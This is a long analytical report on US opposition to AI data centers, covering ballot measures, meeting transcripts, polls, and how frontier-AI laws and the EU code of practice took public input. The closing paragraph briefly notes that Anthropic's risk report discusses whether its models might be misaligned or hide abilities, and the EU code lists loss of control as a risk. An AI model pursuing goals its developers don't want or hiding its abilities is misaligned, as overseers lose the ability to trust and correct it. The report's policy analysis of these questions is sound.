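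Without those two measures, Ballotpedia's list would have 39 entries in eight states. Miklian must then have included three questions that Ballotpedia had not listed three days after the election, or had grouped differently. Other combinations could produce the same totals, but Ballotpedia and Miklian clearly disagree about which questions to include, not about who won.

Other trackers count different sets of measures. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes "voter-approval requirements written to stop a data center", which would cover Janesville. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) gives a total of thirteen states and links to Ballotpedia's page on votes throughout the year. Three more local measures were due for a vote in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

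Support for the restrictive side ranged from 60.1% to 88.3% in Miklian's data, with a median of 77.2%. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, writes that 77% of voters rejected data centers, which would be a different statistic because a median gives a village the same weight as a city. If 80% and 78% of voters oppose data centers in two villages with 500 voters each, and 61% oppose them in a city with 20,000 voters, the median is 78%, but 62% of all the voters are opposed.

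### What voters were asked to decide

Twenty-one of the 41 measures Ballotpedia counted were in Ohio. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. A proposed amendment to the state constitution uses the same threshold, and campaigners had to collect 413,487 valid signatures for it by July 1. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, an approach closer to Port Washington's.

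Thirty-two of Miklian's questions were binding and ten were advisory. The binding votes let some residents overturn a city's decision without persuading a judge that it had broken the law, a power that Hermantown's opponents lacked. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city had rezoned four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents submitted 1,529 signatures, more than the 1,122 they needed, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, and voters rejected all four rezonings in November. An advisory vote leaves the decision with officials, who may ignore the result at some risk in the next election. All seven of the Illinois measures on Ballotpedia's list were advisory.

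Ballotpedia summarizes Monterey Park's ballot question as "Amend the city's land use element to prohibit data centers". In Boulder City, Nevada, the council voted 3–1 to ask voters whether to "Allow data centers within the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area", which the city owns, and the voters said no.

Voters restricted data centers by voting yes on 27 measures and no on 13 others, so a habit of voting no on unfamiliar proposals doesn't explain the results.

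The law helps explain why the questions covered only land and money. In Wisconsin, voters can overrule a city council by petitioning for an ordinance, but only on matters the council could have decided, so an ordinance on how OpenAI trains or tests its models would almost certainly fail. Advisory questions have no legal effect and could cover other subjects, but the ten in November were also about whether to allow or restrict data centers.

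### Republican and Democratic places

Miklian matched 38 of the 39 jurisdictions to their 2024 presidential results. Twenty-nine had voted for Donald Trump and nine for Kamala Harris. The Republican-leaning places voted on 32 ballot questions and the Democratic-leaning ones on nine, and every result went against data centers. Port Washington and Festus are also in counties that usually vote Republican.

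A place's overall vote doesn't show how each party's supporters voted, but it sometimes sets a minimum for the share who took one side. In Trenton, Ohio, Trump won 77.0% of the two-party vote in 2024, and 79.7% of voters took the restrictive side in November 2026. Even if all of Harris's supporters took that side, the other 56.7 points had to come from about 74% of Trump's supporters. In Granville, where Harris won 64.7% and the restrictive side 82.4%, the same calculation gives at least half of Trump's supporters. These figures assume that the party balance among voters was much the same in 2026 as in 2024. Midterm turnout is usually lower, but it would have to shift that balance a great deal before Democrats alone could account for Trenton's result.

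### Turnout and campaign money

Port Washington's turnout was 50.88% of registered voters, high for a local election in spring. About a third of all registered voters supported the ordinance. In Monterey Park, 11,683 people voted on the ban, about a fifth of the population, which includes children and others who can't vote. The November questions shared the ballot with congressional and state races, which normally attract people who would never attend a council meeting. Broader participation makes the referendum results better evidence of local opinion than testimony at a hearing, and less dependent on one motivated group than the results of Georgia's low-turnout commission election in 2025.

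Organizations on the industry's side had far more money. Ruddock reports that Leading the Future, a political committee whose major donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, belongs to a network that spent millions on races around the country. One of its affiliates, Build American AI, concentrated on Ohio. Ruddock cites an analysis by the news site DeSmog that found the group spent at least $2.54 million on television.

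Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group, supported charter amendments against large data centers in ten Ohio cities and villages, and all ten passed. Its co-founder Jessica Baker said these "were not just barely wins".

These figures don't establish that $2.54 million of advertising failed to move these votes, because Ohio also had a close US Senate race in which data centers were a major issue, and much of the network's money went to candidates. They also don't show what would happen if a company spent heavily on a single town's referendum, where a few thousand votes decide the result.

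### Places that did not vote

More than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mahoney. People are more likely to collect signatures where a project has already made them angry, so the places that voted were probably more hostile to data centers than the average American town. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, and the proposal never reached the voters. A count of completed referendums leaves out places like Joplin, where opposition may have been weaker.

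Some places where opponents sought a referendum didn't hold one either. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that the city's tax incentives for a Nebius data center were not subject to a referendum. The clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Opponents in Mason, Michigan, petitioned against a data center ordinance they considered too weak, and the council repealed it instead of holding a referendum. The mayor said waiting for the election would have suspended the city's rules for five months.

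It is therefore hard to tell how much the November median overstates opposition elsewhere. Trapnell reports an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. This suggests that opposition in Ohio extends well beyond the towns that voted, although a temporary ban is a milder measure than a permanent one.

As in Georgia's commission elections, the vote totals don't show why people voted as they did. Jamil Davis, who organized voters in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers when he knocked on their doors. His account suggests one reason, but it comes from conversations in which he was also trying to get people to vote.

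## What people say in local meetings, and how far it concerns AI

Vote totals don't show why people oppose data centers, but speakers at public meetings give reasons. In the largest study of such meetings, speakers talked mostly about land, electricity, infrastructure and utilities, and residents were far more negative than officials. The study did not count warnings about AI itself, and other accounts of meetings contain few clear examples of them. When a pollster asked opponents to explain their opposition in their own words, between 14% and 27% mentioned AI. Still, distrust of AI seems to make people judge data centers more harshly than other large buildings.

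### 1,707 meetings about data centers

For *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) extended LocalView, a public database of local government meetings, to nearly 150,000 transcripts from 48 states, covering 2007 to 2026. They searched for "data center," "data centre" and "server farm" and found at least one of these terms in 1,707 meetings. The share of all meetings that mentioned data centers rose from less than 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% by the spring of 2026. Over the same period, talk of casinos, drug treatment clinics and sports arenas, which neighbors also tend to resist, hardly increased.

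The researchers made new, more accurate transcripts of the 1,707 meetings and divided them into blocks of ten sentences. About 10,000 of these blocks dealt with data centers. The researchers coded 128 blocks by hand for topic, tone and type of speaker. They then gave these examples and detailed instructions to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which coded all the blocks.

Land use was the most common topic, followed by electricity, infrastructure and utilities. The leading topics came up in 25% to 40% of discussions, while noise and traffic came up in 10% to 15%. Speakers were most positive about jobs and most negative about air quality.

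Tone depended heavily on who was talking. Positive passages outnumbered negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points when only officials spoke, but negative passages outnumbered positive ones by about 60 points when members of the public did more than three-quarters of the talking.

According to the paper's abstract, residents are less supportive than officials "when discussing the same proposals". The 85-point difference doesn't quite show this, because it compares comments from different meetings. A council may discuss a routine expansion with no residents present and a widely opposed campus in front of 300 people. Officials' comments could therefore be about less controversial projects on average, which would explain some of the difference.

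### How accurate the coding is

The language model's topic labels matched the human coders' in 75% of the test passages for infrastructure and 97% for noise and traffic. Agreement was 81% on whether a member of the public was speaking and 74% on whether an official was. On tone it was 76%, but many of the disagreements involved neutral passages, which the comparison leaves out. The model labeled only 3 of 50 negative passages as positive and 1 of 17 positive passages as negative.

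High agreement with human coders is weaker evidence of accuracy when a topic is rare. If speakers mention noise in 10 of 100 passages, a model that never detects noise will agree with the coders 90% of the time. Rauh and colleagues also appear to have tested the model on the same 128 passages they had given it as examples, so it probably made more mistakes on the rest. These errors are unlikely to account for an 85-point difference, but they make the exact ranking of topics less certain.

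### No category for harms from AI

The instructions listed 15 topics, from water to tax benefits, and none covered harms from AI itself. "Safety" meant hazardous materials, runoff, fire, electromagnetic effects and the capacity of emergency services. Residents often mean such dangers too. Pasadena Now's *Residents Warn of Environmental, Safety Risks as Pasadena Weighs Data Center Policy* (2026) describes a letter in which 13 people warned the California city about accidents with cryogenic coolants, battery fires and ash full of toxic metals.

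Some concerns about AI may be counted under other topics. If a speaker says that the data center's computers will replace the town's bookkeepers, the model might count the comment under economic development, because its instructions for that topic include "jobs, local hiring, pay". A union member's hope for construction work would be counted there too. A speaker's fear that companies will lose control of a future AI system would fit none of the topics, so only its negative tone would appear in the results.

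The study therefore can't show whether AI risk comes up in one meeting in ten or one in a thousand. Researchers could find out by searching the transcripts for words such as "automation," "surveillance" and "superintelligence," and reading what the speakers said.

### A company's count and a study of Reddit

GatherGov, a company that sells data on local government meetings, analyzed 3,332 mentions of Google, Amazon and Meta data centers in 46 states between March and May 2026. *Real Fears, Travelling Facts* (Adhikari, 2026) reports that 77% of the public's mentions were negative, compared with 24% of officials' mentions. The most common complaints were about energy and rates (729 mentions), infrastructure (680) and water (560). Positive mentions were mostly about jobs, investment and tax revenue.

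Comments varied widely by place. Council members in Seguin, Texas, mentioned Meta's data center 53 times, never negatively, while 99% of the mentions in El Paso were negative, mainly because of water.

GatherGov found officials slightly critical overall, with two-thirds of their mentions neutral and only about 10% positive, whereas Rauh and colleagues found a favorable tone when officials talked among themselves. Officials may be more careful in front of an angry audience, or the three companies may attract more criticism than the industry as a whole. The difference could also come from how GatherGov's software classified mentions, since the company gives no error rates for it.

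People on Reddit don't have to persuade a zoning board, so they have less reason to stick to local issues. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) collected 798 posts about data centers and used a language model, DeepSeek v3.1, to classify them. The model labeled 246 as opposed, 96 as supportive and 456 as neither. Opposing posts received 8.5 times as many comments as supportive ones.

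The researchers then used software to group the opposing posts by reason. The largest group, 43% of the posts, was about water and power use. Another 34% were about secrecy and disputed approvals, 13% were political calls to halt construction, and 8% were about who pays and who benefits.

None of these groups is about harm from AI. This is better evidence than the lack of such a category in the transcript study, because the software formed the groups from the text instead of using a fixed list. But it grouped DeepSeek's one- or two-sentence explanations of the posts, not the posts themselves, so a secondary complaint about AI could easily have been left out. One commenter quoted in the study complains that "we can't opt out of AI" when searching or shopping online. The posts that got the most engagement were about Senator Bernie Sanders's call to pause the construction of AI data centers,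 which he said would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

As Koyama and colleagues acknowledge, Reddit users don't represent the communities affected. Some of the posts were about Canada or Britain.

### How the Morrow County story changed

Adhikari follows one story through several hearings. Amazon opened a data center in Morrow County, Oregon, in 2011. The groundwater there contains dangerous amounts of nitrate, a problem the state had identified by 1990. The sources include farms, food processors, wastewater from the local port, and data centers, whose cooling systems concentrate nitrate already in the water. In March 2026, Amazon agreed to pay $20.5 million to settle a lawsuit against 17 defendants, without admitting guilt. Residents fear that the nitrate has caused cancers and miscarriages, but no official health study has tested this.

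Speakers elsewhere told the story quite differently.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What a speaker said | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Sedgwick County, Kansas | The nitrate "actually caused rare cancers and miscarriages" | Nobody has established the cause |
| April 14 | Harford County, Maryland | The building covered 10,000 square feet, and the harms included birth defects | New details without a clear source |
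| April 15 | Sunbury, Ohio | Amazon "lost" the lawsuit because the plaintiffs could prove contamination | Amazon settled |
| April 21 | Swain County, North Carolina | Amazon paid because it knew a trial would cost far more | A guess about Amazon's motives |
| April 22 | Michigan House committee | The data center caused "a 46% increase in rare cancers" | The figure appears nowhere in the reporting |
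| May 18 | Arlington, Washington | 68 of 70 wells tested exceeded the federal nitrate limit | Accurate, but leaves out the other 16 defendants |

Adhikari compares this to a game of telephone, in which a message changes each time someone passes it on. But the most accurate version came last, which doesn't fit a single chain, so the speakers probably picked up different versions from different places. At the March council meeting in Hermiston, next to Morrow County, nobody mentioned cancer, and a councilmember discussed adding a public safety fee to Amazon's contracts.

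Public comment periods are poorly suited to correcting such errors because officials usually don't reply. Legislators on a committee can question a witness, but Adhikari doesn't mention anyone challenging the 46% figure. In a contested utility case, an opposing lawyer could have demanded its source.

Officials' mistakes can last just as long. Hermantown agreed to update its flawed environmental review only after opponents sued.

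The blogger Andy Masley traces a similar error about electric bills. The wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a closed nuclear plant in New York, rose 267%. This figure was turned into a claim about household bills, which politicians repeated. The fact-checking site PolitiFact identified the mistake, but people who heard the claim at a hearing may never have seen the correction.

Better information may not change many minds. In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) told 2,247 registered voters how much water and electricity a large data center had used in a month. One randomly chosen third also learned that the water would supply seven golf courses, and another third that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes. Opposition stayed above 60% in every group. The experiment did not test whether people change their minds when they learn that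 a claim is false.

### When speakers do bring up AI

Published accounts of meetings contain few examples of people raising harms from AI itself. In the clearest example, Angelle Bradford Rosenberg asked the Louisiana commission about surveillance, and nobody answered.

Councilmember John Geissler said Hermantown's final vote was not about AI, which suggests that the subject had come up there, or at least that he expected people to think the vote was about AI.

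Writers who link local opposition to AI mostly rely on evidence other than statements at local meetings. Spotlight PA (2026) lists "existential fears about AI" among the reasons people join these fights, but doesn't name a meeting where someone expressed them. Bryce (2026), in *Top 10 Reasons Why Communities Are Fighting Data Centers*, includes job losses among the reasons, but cites executives' forecasts and a daughter who lost a writing job to AI. Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, points to complaints about AI-generated "slop" and AI advertisements. None of the three describes a speaker warning that people could lose control of AI, or an official responding to such a warning.

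People may not think much about AI risk when a company wants to build next door, or they may choose to leave it out because zoning boards and utility commissions generally can't act on it. Someone who fears AI and wants to stop a data center has a better chance if they talk about its effect on local wells. Testimony is therefore weak evidence of how many opponents worry about AI.

### Who attends

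Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied who speaks at local meetings about new housing. They collected minutes from planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns around Boston and matched the speakers to voter records. Speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, homeowners, longtime residents and regular voters in local elections. About 63% opposed the housing and 15% supported it. Yet in 2010, most Massachusetts voters voted to keep a law that helps developers build affordable housing.

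Meetings about data centers can be even more one-sided. Bryce cites a hearing in Pocatello, Idaho, where more than 60 people spoke against a project and three spoke in favor. Many speakers also belong to organized groups. Adhikari found that two El Paso coalitions appeared more often than any other organizations in GatherGov's data, and that Stop the Hermantown Data Center appeared at least seven times in three months. These groups' views may still be typical, but a count of speeches can include the same group many times.

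The wider public mostly agrees with the people who speak about data centers at local meetings. In a March Gallup survey, 71% opposed a local AI data center and 27% favored one (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Among people with an opinion, opponents led by about 45 points, compared with about 60 points in the meetings where the public did most of the talking. The two measures aren't identical, but they suggest that public opposition is real, though smaller than the meetings imply. The 2026 referendums suggest the same.

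### What opponents tell pollsters

Researchers at the University of Virginia surveyed about 3,200 adults in June 2026, and roughly two-thirds opposed a data center in their area. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), the most common words in opponents' explanations were "water," "resources" and "environment."

The same survey asked people to rate five influences on their opinion: quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and AI development. Close to 80% of both opponents and supporters had considered all five. AI therefore mattered to most people when it was on a list, but it was not among the words they used most often themselves. The list probably overstates AI's importance, since it is easy to agree that something played a part, though an open question may miss some of it because people tend to mention whatever comes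 to mind first.

Many Americans don't know much about data centers. Kennedy's Pew Research Center report, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026), found that opinion worsened after January 2026 but many people remained unsure or unfamiliar with the subject. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) also found that few people claimed to know a lot. In Pew's earlier survey, cited by Koyama and colleagues, 39% thought data centers were bad for the environment and 38% thought they raised home energy costs, while only 4% saw a benefit for the environment and 6% for home energy costs.

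Gallup asked data center opponents to explain their position in their own words. Half mentioned the use of local resources and a fifth mentioned the cost of living, according to The Washington Times (2026). Masley notes that 14% expressed negative views of AI and 13% had specific concerns about it. These groups may overlap, so the share who mentioned AI is between 14% and 27%. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* quotes the commentator Zac Hill, who counts up to 41% of the opposition as related to AI. Even then, most opponents gave only other reasons.

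### Does distrust of AI predict opposition?

People don't always know why they dislike something, so researchers can also look at how opponents differ from supporters. A good test would compare people who expect the same effect on their bills and live equally far from a site but disagree about AI. Each of the available surveys covers part of this comparison.

*On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), an analysis from Harvard's Salata Institute, describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans. People who thought a local data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. Adjusting for expected pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life cut this difference by about half.

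Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. (Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that it was twice as important as electricity prices in the same survey.) But someone who dislikes data centers for any reason, including AI, will probably expect one to make life worse. The reported analysis has no separate measure of attitudes toward AI, so the quality-of-life result could partly reflect those attitudes.

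The University of Virginia researchers randomly assigned people to consider a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Cole (2026) reports in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* that people opposed data centers even more than nuclear plants. Distrust of developers, Big Tech and the federal government mattered more than proximity. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other facilities on their merits but use the data center to judge the AI industry.

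That conclusion goes somewhat further than the result supports, because a person who distrusts Big Tech may doubt a company's promises about water and taxes without having a strong opinion about AI. But the experiment does make it harder to explain the opposition by distance alone.

*Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), a report from the technology policy think tank ITIF, separates attitudes toward AI from attitudes toward data centers more clearly. In its August 2026 survey of 2,007 adults, most people supported building data centers for online banking or video streaming, but support fell when the purpose was to train AI models. Respondents may have assumed that an AI data center would be larger and use more water. But office space for an AI laboratory was also less popular than data centers for banking or government records, although people generally liked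 offices. An office needs little water or power, so this difference is hard to explain without some dislike of AI.

Public First, the polling company that ran the survey, also found in *The opposition to data centers* (2026) that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers. They are more pessimistic about development in general, but the gap is much wider for data centers. Clark and Halsey similarly found that moderate and heavy users of AI were about 20% more supportive of data centers. These are correlations, and a bitter local fight could also turn someone against AI.

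The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, to 61%. Over the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed at about 39%, and the share who thought government had done too little to regulate it stayed at 68%. Growing dislike of AI therefore can't explain the increase. People who already disliked AI may have started to connect it with data centers as more projects appeared in the news.

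### Nuisance, bills or AI?

Opposition to data centers resembles other fights over land. Bryce has recorded 1,202 rejections or restrictions of renewable energy projects and sees the same concern for property, views and a familiar way of life in both. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) finds that support for data centers drops when voters consider their own community or land near their homes. Zhang and Siddiki's *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* reports that residents of northern Virginia, who have lived near data centers for years, still resist new ones and want specific rules.

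But people's objections appear to go beyond keeping a nuisance away from their own homes. Fewer than four in ten voters in the Change Research survey supported building data centers anywhere in the country. In a poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), 49% favored a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed one, while only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home.

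Anger about bills fits this national opposition better, since a data center in one PJM state can raise capacity costs in another. Energy and rates were also the most common complaints in GatherGov's count. But the Harvard analysis found that expected prices explained less than they first appeared to, and only a fifth of the opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned the cost of living. Bills are probably an important reason for many opponents, but the main reason for relatively few.

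*The American People Really Hate Data Centers* makes the strongest case that AI is the underlying reason for opposition. It argues that people dislike AI, technology companies, big money and new construction, and that water and noise are what they "latch onto". It treats fear of human extinction as only a small factor and gives more weight to jobs. But almost any answer can fit this theory. If someone who opposes a data center mentions water, a believer in the theory can say that water isn't the real reason.

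Masley argues that opponents mostly mean what they say about water and power, after years of news stories on both. If they wanted to punish technology companies, they should also dislike Amazon's warehouses, which are popular. Few Americans strongly disapprove of Google (5%), Microsoft (7%) or Amazon (8%), although 22% strongly disapprove of Meta. Masley admits that this conclusion is convenient for someone who thinks many of the local complaints are mistaken. The conclusion also doesn't explain why the AI office is unpopular.

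The evidence suggests that most of what opponents say concerns local effects, and that dislike of AI helps explain why they are more suspicious of data centers than they would be of a warehouse. It is still unclear how much each contributes to the opposition, partly because few surveys ask about both in enough detail.

One way to find out how far the opposition concerns AI would be to ask what would change people's minds, since a quiet data center that used little water and paid all its own costs would still train AI. Respondents to the University of Virginia survey were asked about money instead. The median person who didn't support a local data center would accept a one-time tax rebate of $10,000, which suggests that many opponents are open to bargaining. But 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. That is close to the share of opponents in Gallup's poll who mentioned AI, although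 there is no evidence that the two groups are the same kind of people.

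## How formal AI policy takes public input

Zoning boards and utility commissions can do little about fears of AI itself, but some governments have asked for views about it. In 2025, the White House collected comments for its AI Action Plan, legislators in California and New York wrote laws for frontier AI developers, and the European Commission finished a code of practice with help from nearly a thousand outside participants. The laws and the code make companies disclose how they manage the risks of their models and report serious incidents, which no rate case does. The general public had little visible effect on the plan, the laws, or the code.

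| Question | AI Action Plan | State frontier-AI laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could speak? | Anyone, in writing, for 37 days | Anyone could write to legislators; committees heard brief testimony | Companies, organizations and experts who signed up |
| Who did? | About 9,300 individuals and more than 700 organizations | Mainly companies, industry associations, advocates and researchers | Nearly 1,000 participants |
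| What did officials publish? | The responses, with some material removed | Bills, committee analyses and votes | Three drafts and the final code |
| Did they have to answer? | No | No | No, though the chairs explained their changes |
| What changed? | Little that anyone can trace to individuals | California dropped audits; New York dropped a ban on unsafe releases | Discrimination became an optional risk to assess |
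| Who can refuse a model? | Nobody | Nobody | The Commission can restrict or withdraw one that is on the market |

### Comments on the AI Action Plan

The White House's science office took public comments on its AI Action Plan from February 6 to March 15, 2025. The *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, from NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, invited input from "all interested parties" on a plan meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and spare companies unnecessary burdens. People could ask for slower AI development, but the president had already chosen the opposite goal.

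NITRD published 10,068 responses after working to remove proprietary and copyrighted material. The White House (2025) said the volume showed "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI". Michigan's utility commission received half as many comments on the contracts for a single data center.

Individuals sent about 93% of the responses, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by IFP, a Washington think tank. Around 95% of these individuals wrote about AI and copyright, often because they were worried about artists. IFP judged more than 90% of the individual responses to be very short, negative and without substance. It then looked for policy ideas in the 721 responses from organizations.

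Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort all the responses and discarded only 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. IFP's estimate implies that more than 8,000 lacked substance, about 17 times as many. The difference depends mostly on whether a short objection counts as input. One discarded response said that AI "has no place in the future of America", which a town council would have counted as opposition.

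People chose whether to respond, and artists and writers had an obvious reason to, so the responses are not the "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI" that Carvão and colleagues describe. The paper's "civil society" category also includes industry associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase, which makes its contrast between industry and civil society less clear than it appears.

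IFP counted 4,784 recommendations from organizations. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure, including faster permits for data centers and their power supply. Another 605 concerned evidence of risks, such as standard tests for dangerous abilities and a system for reporting incidents. IFP found that frontier AI developers tended to avoid the second topic. Anthropic was an exception, and Carvão and colleagues quote its proposal that developers "should be required to test their systems" if there is evidence of critical risks to national security.

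The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with 755 comments from organizations. The plan adopted popular requests for AI education, investment in the power grid and cooperation between government and industry. It went further on data centers than commenters had asked, promising to speed up permits partly by weakening environmental rules. It left out copyright, privacy legislation and safeguards for high-risk uses, all of which organizations had often raised. Copyright was also the concern of nearly all the individuals who commented.

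The overlap doesn't prove that comments influenced the plan, since the administration already wanted more data centers. The omission of copyright is more informative, because President Trump discussed copyright in his speech on the day of the release. The White House had evidently considered the subject and chosen to leave it out, without telling the commenters why.

The Trump administration had no duty to respond to people who commented on the AI Action Plan, because the plan was only advice to federal agencies. When an agency proposes a binding rule, it must consider public comments, and a court can overturn the rule if the agency ignores an important objection. Trump signed a binding order on data center permits the day the plan was released, but he could do that without asking for comments.

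### What commenters offer as evidence

An agency that asks for comments on AI mostly has to rely on what people choose to send, unlike a commission hearing a rate case. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often.

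Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments offer little support for the common fear that industry controls regulation by overwhelming officials with technical information. But citations are an imperfect measure of information, because a company can describe unpublished tests of its own models without citing anything. Companies can also lobby officials in private. The paper's discussion says businesses most often refer to their own research, but its results don't support this. About 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities.

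Tran and colleagues also left out most members of the public by removing attachments shorter than two pages, which excluded 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals. They reasoned that such short comments rarely contain much substance. This filter is sensible for a study of evidence, but an official who used it would hear mainly from organizations.

Even a duty to respond to comments may not change much. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments to reject them, which helped the agencies defend their rules in court.

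The consultations also reached few people who weren't already following AI policy. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of how three governments consulted the public on AI risk, found that all three relied heavily on government websites. It found little evidence of targeted outreach beyond speeches and formal channels in the American case, a 2024 request for comments under President Biden. Few people hear about a Federal Register notice from a neighbor, as a resident of Hermantown could about a data center.

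### California's law on frontier AI

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. The group published a draft in March 2025 with a feedback form. The group received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The final version summarized the feedback and explained how the group had used it. These contributors got a better response than the 10,068 who wrote to the White House, but the form was meant for experts.

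Senator Scott Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to include many of the group's recommendations. Residents could write to legislators or attend committee hearings. California committees usually give a few main witnesses on each side limited time to speak, while other people state their name and position. SB 53's sponsors included two AI safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and several industry associations opposed it. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before the final vote, and Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

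SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations:

- **Safety framework.** The company must publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow what it has published. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
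- **Release reports.** When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
- **Incident reports.** It must tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
- **Internal use.** It must send the same office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company.

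The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Members of the public can report incidents to the emergency services office too, although few outsiders would be able to notice one. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, and the office will instead publish anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027. Companies can remove trade secrets from their public documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

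Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. California can punish a company for breaking its own safety framework, but it can't block the release of a model the way a town council can block the construction of a data center.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated major changes with the legislature, without a public hearing, before signing the bill in December. The final law closely follows California's frontier AI law, drops the ban, and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

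New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than California, 72 hours instead of 15 days. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, a requirement that California had dropped. The audits begin in 2028. Until then, American states let the companies decide whether outsiders check their safety work.

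### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. The European Commission asked for written views on the code in the summer of 2024 and invited companies, civil society groups, academics and other experts to join four working groups. Independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025.

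Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The Commission had a practical reason to listen to the developers, because a voluntary code achieves little if nobody signs it. But the companies had more opportunity to shape the code than the people it was meant to protect.

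Participants argued over which risks every signatory with a highly capable model would have to assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft made assessing it optional despite objections from civil society groups. The final code requires these signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Participants could argue for or against listing a particular harm, then check the next draft to see whether they had succeeded.

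Signatories must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and must normally have outside evaluators examine their most capable models. They need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and risk assessments, and only where publication helps to reduce the risks.

Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to comply with the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order a company to withdraw it.

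Of the powers in the three processes, this one is closest to a council's power to refuse a rezoning, though the Commission uses it after a company has released a model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, but ordinary users have no equivalent right to start a case.

### What outside reviewers learned about Anthropic

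Anthropic's reports are a good example of what the public can now learn about a frontier developer. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, argues at length about whether its models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers don't want. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm. The report also covers unreleased models. No utility commission could have required a data center's owner to produce such a document.

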